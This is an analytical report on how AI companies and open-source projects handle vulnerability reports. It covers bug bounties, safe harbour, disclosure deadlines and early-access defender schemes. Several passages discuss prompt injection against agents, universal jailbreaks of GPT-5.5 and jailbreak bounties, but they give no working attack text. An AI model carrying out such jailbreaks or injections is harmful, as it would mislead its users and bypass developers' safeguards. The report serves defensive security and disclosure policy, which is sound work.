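Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. The 41% may overstate these problems' share of all harm, because the database relies heavily on media reports, and a chatbot's offensive answer makes the news more easily than a data theft that a company fixes quietly. Even so, the gap is large, and ordinary users are likely to notice these problems.

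### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI has changed its position most clearly. According to a 2024 copy of its bounty rules, it sent reports about model behaviour to a separate form and generally paid nothing for them. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that create a real risk of harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injection against agents, harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, and leaks of proprietary information. The safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a finder who picks the wrong programme doesn't have to start again.

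The safety programme started with rewards of up to $7,500, according to Quinn. Security rewards are far higher. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised them in November 2026 to as much as $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product. Exceptional findings can earn $100,000 before bonuses.

For prompt injection, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. Staff can check this quickly because an attack that succeeds half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. But the email attack from the previous section, with a success rate of 7%, would fall far short of the threshold. A lower threshold for attacks that someone can send cheaply to many people would cover this case, but it would require more testing for each report.

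Anthropic treats flaws in its software differently from flaws in its models' answers. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne and sent finders to a paid bounty. The bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email those to a dedicated address, but describes no reward or timetable for them. Anthropic doesn't mention prompt injection in the rules, so a finder may have to guess whether an attack on an assistant is a flaw in the code or in the model's responses.

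The bounty rules give one address for reporting jailbreaks, while Anthropic's website policy and *Voluntary Commitments* give another. Both may work, but a company would need to combine the two inboxes to count these reports.

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes but pay well for some of them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak must draw out detailed, harmful information about biological threats. Earlier rounds offered $15,000 and then $25,000, the latter in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) ran from April to June and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions.

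| Programme | Who can take part | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Public | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Public | Reliable prompt injection, harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information | $7,500 at launch |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 bio bounty | Vetted applicants | A universal jailbreak on biological questions | $25,000 |
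| Anthropic bug bounty | Public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Not stated in the programme rules |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 |

The jailbreak programmes have much stricter secrecy terms. Under Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement, participants need permission to publish any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, model response, finding and message. Secrecy makes sense for a prompt that helps someone make a biological weapon, but the agreements also prevent participants from publishing harmless details, such as how many jailbreaks they reported.

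Anthropic's public bounty is less restrictive. It supports researchers' right to publish and does not try to stop them from reporting a similar flaw to another company. But it asks them to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone about the flaw, and sets no deadline for giving it. Because the safe harbour depends on following the rules, a researcher who published after ninety days of silence could lose it.

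### Google, Microsoft and Meta

At the time of the study, Google, Microsoft and Meta all encouraged reports of AI flaws but handled them differently. Google had a separate programme for abuse risks, meaning ways to misuse a product's features, and judged those reports by the probability and impact of the abuse. It accepted reports of model extraction, explaining that a model's design and parameters can be valuable intellectual property. Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust rewards and their criteria. It also published a severity table for AI flaws, which helps finders estimate how it will rate a report.

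GitHub, which Microsoft owns, won't pay for a report of prompt injection in its Copilot coding assistant if the report shows only that hidden text can influence Copilot's output. It may pay if the text leads to an unauthorised action or exposes data from another repository. Finders also have to work out who owns the affected feature, because GitHub handles some Copilot reports itself and sends those about the Copilot Chat extension to Microsoft.

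Meta, which also develops open-weight models (Llama), excluded problems that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently and reduced rewards when a flaw gave only limited internal access. A researcher can run a downloaded Llama model hundreds of times without a Meta account, so measuring how often an attack works is easier than on a hosted service.

The study doesn't compare these three companies' secrecy terms or safe harbour. Programmes can also change quickly. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, October 2026) reported that Google had frozen its open-source bounty amid a flood of poorly researched, AI-generated reports.

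### Safe harbour for AI research

Ordinary safe harbour doesn't always cover someone testing a model's behaviour. Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and follow its rules, but it alone decides who has done so. It is unclear whether the promise covers testing for jailbreaks, which the same rules place out of scope. OpenAI's 2024 rules, by contrast, explicitly extended safe harbour to model research, even though the company usually wouldn't pay for the results.

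HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* now offers companies two standard statements, one for traditional security research and another for AI research. The AI statement covers tests for unintended outputs and for ways around a model's safety measures. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The waiver matters to researchers who need a script to run the same attack 200 times, which terms of service may prohibit.

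The AI statement applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A small company that builds an email assistant on another developer's model therefore can't use it to authorise tests of that model. HackerOne listed the traditional statement as adopted for Anthropic's old unpaid programme, but lists neither statement for the new bounty. Anthropic's own promise still applies, though it lacks the standard wording on terms of service and claims by third parties.

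These promises matter because the law gives researchers only partial protection. US federal prosecutors have had a policy against charging good-faith security researchers since 2022, but disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) explains that it doesn't bind courts, state authorities or private companies that sue. Britain has no statutory defence for such researchers.

### Should companies accept jailbreaks and false output?

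Companies have sensible reasons to exclude reports of jailbreaks and false answers from ordinary bounties. A bounty pays for a discrete problem that an engineer can fix, and OpenAI has argued that model flaws don't fit this pattern. A finder could also claim dozens of rewards by rewording one jailbreak. False answers are even more numerous, and a report of one wrong date is of little use. Staff who read such reports would have less time for reports of serious problems such as stolen email.

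A report can still be useful without a complete fix. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that developers could use reports to improve later models, or to pause a deployment when the danger is severe enough. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently find some jailbreak reports useful, since they pay tens of thousands of dollars for them. Their private programmes limit duplicates by asking for universal techniques and rewarding only new ones, or only the first.

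Other organisations have ways to handle less dramatic cases. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty for generative AI, accepts two separate categories: attacks that make an application read, write or run something, and jailbreaks that affect only a model's output. Rewards across the programme range from $500 to $15,000. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

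The main weakness of the current programmes is their poor coverage of jailbreaks that fall between trivial ones and universal biological ones. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that produced harmful answers to every malicious cyber query tested. According to *Policy Pulse*, experts took six hours to develop it. If an independent researcher had found the same jailbreak, it would have been outside the listed scope of OpenAI's public safety bounty, which excluded jailbreaks, and of the GPT-5.5 bounty open at the time, which covered only biology. OpenAI considers some unlisted flaws case by case, but it asks that they have a discrete fix, and this one might not have had one.

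It seems reasonable for a company to refuse to pay for reports of most jailbreaks and nearly all false answers. Refusing to accept those reports at all is harder to defend, especially when many people report the same harm. An unpaid reporting form costs much less than a bounty, and duplicate reports help show how widespread a problem is. Piao and colleagues likewise do not ask companies to put all content problems in scope, but recommend that companies at least track them and share data with outside researchers.

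### Repeating the survey every year

Repeating the study every year with the same method would show whether more vendors had a reporting channel, mentioned AI, accepted particular flaws or offered safe harbour. Much of the work would be straightforward because the study's dataset and coding rules are public and HackerOne keeps dated versions of its customers' policies. Those versions show, for example, that Anthropic closed its unpaid programme on 7 May 2026.

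The choice of companies would affect the results. If the next survey added 50 start-ups with no reporting channel, the share of companies without one would rise from 36% to 46%, even if none of the original 264 changed anything. To avoid this, the researchers could follow the original companies every year and report newcomers separately.

The share of mentions that put a flaw in scope could also give a false impression of progress. Eight of the eleven mentions of jailbreaks were exclusions. If four of those vendors deleted the exclusion without accepting jailbreaks, the share in scope would rise from 27% to 43% (three of seven). Reporting the number of accepting vendors out of all 264 would avoid this, since that number would stay at three.

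Some changes wouldn't show up in the main results. OpenAI was already among the 46 proactive vendors because it had an unpaid channel for AI reports, so its new safety bounty would leave that total unchanged. To catch such changes, a yearly survey would need to report the smaller groups within each profile, along with rewards and secrecy terms. It would still miss private programmes whose rules only invited researchers can see. Ten vendors in the original sample ran such a programme.

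Even a complete collection of policies wouldn't show how long companies take to reply, how many valid reports they reject, or whether they keep their safe harbour promises. Cursor fixed an AI flaw that its policy didn't mention, while other companies have left reported flaws unfixed. Piao and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Boucher and Anderson told several companies that hidden characters could disrupt their language models. They received little response, and most of the model providers had no fix in place at the time. To measure how companies handle reports, a barometer would need them to publish how many AI reports they receive, accept and resolve, and how long each step takes.

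## How long a flaw is kept private

Once a company or maintainer has accepted a report, the finder has to decide how long to wait before publishing. Waiting gives the maintainers time to build a fix and users time to install it. It also gives other people time to find the same flaw, and some of them will exploit it instead of reporting it. A longer wait makes more sense when a flaw is slow to fix and hard to find. Language models have made flaws much easier to find and somewhat easier to fix, but they have done less to help users install updates.

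### A simple model

If other people find a private flaw at a constant rate of r per month, the chance that nobody else has found it after T months is e^(-rT). The two rates below are illustrative, not measured.

| Time since the report | Still private at r = 0.1 | Still private at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 98% | 89% |
| 30 days | 90% | 61% |
| 45 days | 86% | 47% |
| 60 days | 82% | 37% |
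| 90 days | 74% | 22% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 raises the chance of keeping the secret from 74% to 90% at the lower rate, and from 22% to 61% at the higher rate. But the shorter window helps only if the fix also arrives sooner, because otherwise the finder publishes a flaw that nobody can patch.

In the same model, if maintainers need 60 days to fix a flaw under a 90-day window and r = 0.5, an outsider knows about the flaw for an expected 22 days before users have a patch. If a 30-day deadline makes the maintainers finish in 30 days, that falls to about 6 days. If they still need 60 days, the flaw is public for the second month and the expected exposure rises to 36 days. The shorter window therefore reduces exposure only if at least 48% of such maintainers meet the 30-day deadline, or at least 86% when r = 0.1.

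This calculation counts everyone else who finds the flaw as an attacker. Many are researchers, so the true break-even points are higher. But users who learn of an unpatched flaw can sometimes protect themselves by switching off the affected feature, so early publication is less harmful than the calculation implies.

A single rate for all flaws is also too simple. On oss-security, a public mailing list about security in open-source software, Dahlman (2026) distinguished a flaw that someone finds by running a small model on a home computer from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. Thousands of people could repeat the first search this week, but very few could repeat the second. A finder who recorded the cost of each discovery could use it to decide how long to keep the flaw private, though costs fall quickly and last year's figure may now be too high.

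### What is known about rediscovery

Anthropic reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve. It could estimate that rate from its own records by dividing the number of duplicate discoveries by the total time its reports stayed private. If 1,000 flaws each stayed private for two months and other people reported 100 of them in that time, the rate would be about 100/2,000, or 0.05 per flaw per month. The estimate would be too low, because attackers don't report what they find.

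The best-documented recent case involves PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In August 2026, the security company Calif found a critical flaw in it using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Wiz, another security company, independently found the same flaw and a second one, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Both companies reported their findings, and the maintainers released fixes in October. A second finder therefore turned up within about two months. The chance of that is 63% at r = 0.5 and 18% at r = 0.1, so the case is consistent with either rate. PHP also gets far more attention than most software, so the case is weak evidence of the rate for an obscure library.

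Some weak evidence points the other way. ROI AI (2026), which uses language models to find flaws, wrote on oss-security that it had sent about a dozen reports to the cloud-computing project OpenStack and that the maintainer had not called any of them a duplicate. Even if none was, a sample of twelve is compatible with a true duplicate rate of up to about 22%.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attacks now begin, on average, a week before the patch. The figure was about 63 days in 2018–19 and fell below zero in 2024. The average excludes flaws that were never exploited, including any that stayed private until they were fixed, so it can't show how often secrecy fails.

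A hint can also raise the rate suddenly. Madhavapeddy cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities with their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models need less help. Using a constant r in the formula assumes the flaw stays secret, but a careless comment in a public code review could end that secrecy within hours.

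### Anthropic's deadlines

The changes that Anthropic announced in November 2026 affect several time limits.

| Time limit | Reports before 1 January 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication, all other severities | 90 days | 45 days |
| Escalation to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
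| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

The main disclosure window ends early if a patch is released. Anthropic then aims to tell defenders publicly that the flaw exists, but withholds the full technical details for another 30 days so that users can update. It may shorten this delay if the details are already known or would help stop attacks, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

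Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, or 7 more if attackers are using the flaw. Anthropic may also change a deadline for an exceptionally complex fix. Anthropic says an individual timetable may be needed for flaws in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. When one pattern affects many projects at once, it aims to give every maintainer what they need before publishing.

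The bug in the image library, which scored "high", shows how tight the new limits are. A 30-day window would have ended on 3 April, and the 14-day extension would have moved the deadline to 17 April. The maintainers finished the patch by 14 April, but their chosen release date was 20 April, three days after the extended deadline.

The disclosure deadline now depends partly on a flaw's severity, which gives maintainers a small reason to dispute the rating. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when they disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw "medium" instead of "high" gains 15 days. If there is evidence of attacks, the seven-day limit starts regardless of the rating.

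Anthropic disclosed in November that it had not published some critical and high-severity flaws within its old 90-day deadline. It is giving their maintainers another 30 days and will then publish the reports on its dashboard, under the updated policy that starts on 1 January. Other reports already in progress keep the 90-day deadline. A deadline puts less pressure on maintainers if it can pass without an announcement, so it matters whether Anthropic publishes on the new dates.

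The new limits also don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models scan open-source projects and send maintainers the results directly. That exemption seems sensible because an unreviewed finding may be wrong, and a 30-day limit would force volunteers to investigate every false alarm within that time.

### Project Zero's fixed date

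Project Zero has chosen a much simpler rule, which it calls "Full X", under which it publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. X is now 90 and will fall in two steps. Silvanovich explains that the team finds too many flaws to negotiate each one and wants a rule that software can apply. The team has dropped the 14-day grace period but will still track whether a vendor has fixed the flaw.

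Because the date now depends only on the report, the first stage keeps some vendors' flaws private for longer than before. One example is the image-library bug, which the maintainers fixed on day 47.

| Rule | Details public | Compared with the fix on day 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (until November 2026) | Day 77 | 30 days after |
| Full 90 (now) | Day 90 | 43 days after |
| Full 60 (from February 2027) | Day 60 | 13 days after |
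| Full 30 (from January 2028) | Day 30 | 17 days before |

A vendor can ask for earlier publication. Only slow vendors lose time immediately. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 83. The details used to come out on day 113, but under Full 90 they come out on day 90, which gives users a week to install the patch.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a major one. Severity changes only the damage, so r in the model stays the same. But maintainers have limited hours, and deadlines influence how they spend them. Vendors warned Project Zero that an aggressive deadline could make them fix its bugs ahead of worse ones that other people had reported. Anthropic's extra 15 days for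 lesser flaws reduce this risk. Project Zero responds that it reports only flaws with substantial severity. That works for a specialist team, but it wouldn't work well for a finder that reports everything.

Vendors also worried that they might stop trying if they couldn't meet a deadline. Project Zero responded by lowering the limit in stages. It will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that software companies could not simply patch. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under Google's separate seven-day rule.

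One case from 2026 gives some idea of how far ordinary projects are from meeting a 30-day limit. A researcher reported a low-severity memory flaw in the Apache web server on 27 April. The project fixed it on 3 June (day 37) and announced it on 8 June (day 42), according to *CVE-2026-44185* (Covener, 2026). The announcement would have met Anthropic's new limit for lesser flaws with three days to spare. Full 30 would have made the flaw public a week before the fix. Apache had little reason to hurry with a low-severity flaw, so it might well have met a shorter deadline.

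### OpenAI's open timetable and the PHP flaws

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from similar expectations about AI. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it predicted that its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, and that maintainers might need longer to fix them properly. It therefore left its disclosure timelines "open-ended by default".

Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each report before it goes out, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if it sees credible evidence of attacks, if it can't reach the maintainer, if the maintainer hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence", or if disclosure is necessary to protect users or the public. It can also inform government agencies and coordinators such as CERT/CC.

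This helps a volunteer who is working steadily on a hard bug. It is less useful against a vendor that delays, because nobody can predict when OpenAI will decide that the vendor is no longer working diligently. Google's researchers saw many such delays when they let vendors choose the date. OpenAI wrote the policy before models made rediscovery as likely as Anthropic and Project Zero now believe it is, and the PHP flaws have since led the company to reconsider the question.

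OpenAI, Wiz, the PHP maintainers and other companies kept the details of those flaws private for about two months while they prepared fixes. Anthropic's new 30-day limit would have expired sooner, even with a 14-day extension, although its exception for complex fixes might have applied. The secrecy nearly lasted, but Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that the process "broke down" at the moment of release. Companies rushed to patch, and many sites went offline as a precaution.

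The next day, Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, described the five-stage process that OpenAI had drawn from the experience, intended for critical flaws in widely used software:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also point advanced models at the patch to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need to prepare defences get a head start.
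3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Maintainers inform more distributors and operators once the plans for the fix are settled.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

OpenAI sets no length for any stage and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long a window should last. It lists events that should prompt participants to revisit the timetable: attacks, a leak, a public patch that reveals the flaw, or a stalled fix that raises the risk to users. Checking the first stage with advanced models takes time but could prevent a rushed patch that fails. The middle stages extend the private period and add people who might leak the flaw. Whether the extra preparation is worth that risk depends on how many systems the early recipients can protect. That number will be large for PHP and small for most libraries.

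### When the fix reveals the flaw

An open-source project usually develops in public, so a flaw can become public when a maintainer proposes the fix, well before users can install it. Madhavapeddy, who maintains cohttp, a library for building web servers in the OCaml programming language, saw how little time this may leave. In August 2026 he received a private report of a path traversal flaw, a bug that lets a visitor request files outside the folder a server is supposed to share. An attacker could replace the slashes in "../../" with %2f, and cohttp would fail to recognise the instruction to move up two folders. Sapphire Livingstone found and reported the flaw, according to *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, and Madhavapeddy says Anthropic's Claude Fable helped.

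Madhavapeddy asked his own copy of Claude Fable to look for similar problems, but it refused on security grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, accepted the request and found several. His agent then wrote a working attack on a local server in under a minute. He opened the fix publicly so others could review it, which he expected to take a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests with the same kind of disguised slashes.

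Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were reading public repositories. That is plausible, especially given how quickly his own agent wrote an attack. But scanners have sent disguised path traversal requests to web servers for many years, whatever software the servers run, and he doesn't report how often his site received them before he published the fix. The ten-minute interval could therefore be partly coincidence. A comparison with the previous month's logs would largely settle the question.

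In April 2026, Calif told nginx about a flaw in how web servers limit request headers, and nginx released a fix the next day. Calif reported the flaw to Apache on 27 May, and Apache wrote a fix the same day. Calif then gave the public code changes to an AI model and learned that three other servers, Microsoft IIS, Envoy and Pingora, had the same flaw. It told their maintainers and published its account early because it reasoned that any capable model could find the flaw from those changes. The quick fixes by nginx and Apache left the other three projects less time to fix the flaw before it became public.

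Attackers can also search for fixes that a project has made in its current code but not in its released versions. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says these gaps were once very hard to find and are now very easy to find. ROI AI uses language models at an earlier stage to find engineers who reveal security problems in bug reports, commit comments and code reviews.

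These cases support Project Zero's decision to stop waiting 30 days after a patch. Once an attacker can read the fix, hiding the written explanation mainly slows down people without a good model, including some defenders. Anthropic's 30-day delay may still help when the patch is hard to interpret or comes as a compiled program. It probably protects very little when the patch is a short change to public code.

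Users remain exposed in either case. After cohttp 6.3.0 came out, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the library as vulnerable in every version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, with no fixed package available. Willis (2025) describes a similar delay in products built on other companies' chips, where the supplier's patch must go through the product's manufacturer before the owner can install it. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the first company in that chain and may leave too little time for the rest.

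### The maintainers' time

Maintainers have to do more work in these shorter windows. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in one month, according to Willison (2026). About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but was now taking three or four weeks, so he had to publish fixes marked "CVE-PENDING". That wait would take up most of a 30-day window.

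Keeping a flaw private takes work. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, points out that maintainers handling a private flaw can't use their public code repository, their usual automated tests or their regular volunteer reviewers. They also have to keep track of who knows what about each flaw. Large companies employ teams for this and still make mistakes. Curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of products, no longer keeps most reports private and now asks people to post low- and medium-severity flaws in its public bug tracker. Bressers recommends that other projects do something similar, though he describes the likely effects as speculation.

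In April, Jeremy Stanley, who helps lead OpenStack's vulnerability team, had considered the more drastic step of giving up secrecy for all flaws reported with the help of a language model. In Stanley (2026), *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, he wrote that he was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any such flaw. He also worried that companies might train their models on researchers' conversations about private flaws, and that the models might then reveal those flaws to other users. Dahlman doubted this second risk, because training a model takes longer than the 14 days the lists allow for an embargo.

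*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) supports the general argument. Valsorda used to lead security for the Go programming language, and he told new colleagues that they owed researchers a quick answer in return for confidentiality. He now thinks that maintainers and attackers can run the same models, and that both struggle to tell which results are real. If so, a private report gives the maintainer little that an attacker can't also get.

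Others on the list objected. Dahlman argued that making a flaw public doesn't reduce the work of fixing it and interrupts maintainers who would otherwise choose when to do it. ROI AI, which had privately reported a serious flaw to OpenStack and then seen it made public, wrote that it wouldn't have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. This is a real drawback, because finders who feel betrayed may stop reporting. Emily Fox of Red Hat, a company that sells and supports open-source software, likewise argues that people and trust should guide the process, however fast AI finds flaws (Fox 2026, *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*).

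Deciding whether to keep a flaw private by its severity, as curl does, seems better than dropping secrecy for everything an AI finds. Knowing that an AI found a flaw gives only a rough idea of how easily someone else could find it, and no idea of how much damage it could do. Handling a low-severity flaw in public saves the maintainer effort and does limited harm if an attacker reads about it. For a critical flaw, even two weeks of secrecy may be worth the effort. Many finders and projects still prefer to handle reports privately. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that more projects are opening private channels and that researchers are using them in record numbers.

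Finders can make a short window easier to meet by doing more of the work themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects. Anthropic includes a candidate patch where it can and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Agreeing on a pace may matter more than any of the deadlines, because a volunteer who gets 20 reports on the same day would otherwise have to fix them all by the same date.

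Patching quickly can also cause damage. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite them as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking things. Shorter disclosure windows leave less time to test patches, and administrators who have had a bad update may wait longer to install the next one.

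### Hosted, installed and downloaded models

All of these windows were designed for software that people install. Anthropic's 30 and 45 days, for example, don't apply to flaws in Claude itself. How long an AI flaw should stay private depends largely on how people get the model.

When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can change the model or add a filter for everyone at once. Users don't have to install anything, so the finder has no reason to wait for them after the fix. A 30-day window is realistic for a flaw that a filter can block. A partial fix, like the one that left the email attack working 1.5% of the time, is harder to fit into a window, because publishing the exact email would invite other people to improve it. The finder could publish when a retest meets an agreed threshold or when the window ends. If the window ends first, the finder could keep the working email private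 for longer.

An AI product that runs on the user's computer, such as a code editor with an assistant, has the same gap as any other program between the release of a fix and its installation. Some of these products send their requests to a hosted model, so the developer can filter out the known attack on its servers within hours and release the software update later. The filter may justify keeping the flaw private somewhat longer, provided attackers can't easily get around it.

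For an open-weight model, a private period gives companies that run it time to add filters or limit what the model is allowed to do. There is no reason to extend the period for the remaining copies, because the developer can't recall them. At r = 0.1, a flaw also has only a 30% chance of staying private for a year.

For open-weight models, the type of flaw matters more than the number of days it is kept private. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, so hiding one jailbreak does little to protect the public. A prompt injection flaw, however, puts whoever is running the model at risk. A company that uses an open-weight model to read its customers' email would benefit from a private warning and a few weeks to restrict the assistant's access. The finder would first have to identify such companies, and the developer may not know who they are either, because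 the model is free to download.

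## Who is told before the public

During a disclosure window, the finder and the maintainer are rarely the only people who know about a flaw. The finder may ask a coordinator for help. The maintainer may warn Linux distributors and other companies that pass the software on, so that they can prepare updates. For example, several other companies knew of the PHP flaws before the release. Government agencies also learn of some flaws early. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA tries to arrange for the vendor, the reporter and the agency to publish at the same time, but all three may have known about the flaw for weeks by then.

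In 2026, AI companies, software suppliers and the US government set up larger schemes that help selected defenders first. Some give defenders a model that finds flaws, while others tell them about flaws or give them fixes.

| Scheme | Who can take part | What participants get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations that Anthropic selects | A restricted model that finds flaws |
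| Daybreak (OpenAI) | Defenders who pass OpenAI's checks | Models that allow more security work |
| Athena (Chainguard) | Coalition members; Chainguard's customers also get fixes | Shared findings and early fixes |
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | Paying subscribers | Fixes for older versions of software |
| Gold Eagle (US government) | AI companies, infrastructure operators and open-source projects that volunteer | Checked findings and advice on what to fix first |

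### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic uses Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release on safety and national-security grounds. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A bank can run the model on the open-source libraries in its own systems and learn about flaws before the libraries' maintainers do. It can then switch off an affected feature or repair its own copy the same day. Other users of the library have to wait for the bank to report the flaw and the maintainers to release a fix.

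OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May 2026 with three levels of access. Saini explains in *Security and Vendor response* that anyone could use the standard GPT-5.5 model, while only verified defenders could use a version with "Trusted Access for Cyber". OpenAI reserved a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved work such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. It judges each application by the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to handle the model safely. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Major vulnerability found in ancient TACACS+ networking protocol* that OpenAI also gave Ukraine's government access in September.

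The value of this access depends on which models everyone else can use. When Claude Fable refused to look for more flaws in the cohttp library, DeepSeek V4 Pro found several. An attacker can use a model like that without applying to anyone. Approved defenders therefore get a head start if the restricted model is much better, but otherwise the approval process mainly slows down defenders who follow the rules.

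Security teams can also lose access to a model. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Mythos and Claude Fable 5 offline, citing security worries, and relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A team that relied only on those models would have had to stop scanning.

One part of Daybreak, Patch the Planet, helps maintainers directly. OpenAI pays researchers and gives them a tool to turn a finding into a fix in the project's public code. More than 30 projects have joined, including curl and Python, and an early five-day effort produced dozens of fixes. Every user of those projects can install the fixes. But Saini notes that this programme is small compared with the commercial ones.

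### Athena

Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, launched the Athena coalition on 15 June 2026. Its first members included JPMorganChase, Cisco, Cloudflare and PwC. Members use an encrypted portal to submit flaws that are still private, many of which they found through Glasswing or Daybreak. They choose who may see each finding and how long the embargo lasts.

Chainguard removes duplicates, traces when each flaw entered the code, and checks whether the project's newest code already fixes it. It publishes the data in OSV, a standard format for open-source vulnerabilities. It also prepares repaired builds and private copies of the code, which members receive before public disclosure, and Chainguard's paying customers can get the fixes early too.

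Suppose that, in the image-library case, a member had submitted the overflow on 4 March and Chainguard had finished a repaired build by 20 March. A bank in the coalition could then have installed it 31 days before the maintainers' public release on 20 April. The photo site, which updated within two days of that release, would have been exposed for a month longer than the bank.

A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so anyone who receives a repaired build can work out an attack, even if Chainguard never sends the original report. The submitter also sets the embargo, so a member could ask for a longer private period than the maintainers need.

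When Athena launched, Chainguard said it had already processed over 20,000 findings and released more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. Three weeks later it put the number of findings above 40,000. These totals are a poor measure of how much safer the public is, because a processed finding may not be a new flaw and a patch for members may not be in the project's own code.

Large companies often run old versions of software and can't easily move to the latest release. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell adapts fixes to the versions they already have. Red Hat has promised to send its fixes back to the original projects. At launch, the two companies offered Lightwell's more exclusive tier only to financial firms.

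### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to create a clearing house for flaws that AI finds. The order put the Treasury secretary in charge, in consultation with cybersecurity and defence officials, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The administration launched the clearing house as Gold Eagle on 14 July.

Gold Eagle is meant to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, check whether reported flaws are real, decide which matter most, and help distribute patches. Reports enter through VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. In August CISA released software to screen large numbers of AI-assisted reports and remove duplicates. A report that meets the requirements then opens a case in VINCE (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). A researcher with an ordinary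 report can keep using VINCE directly (the law firm Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026).

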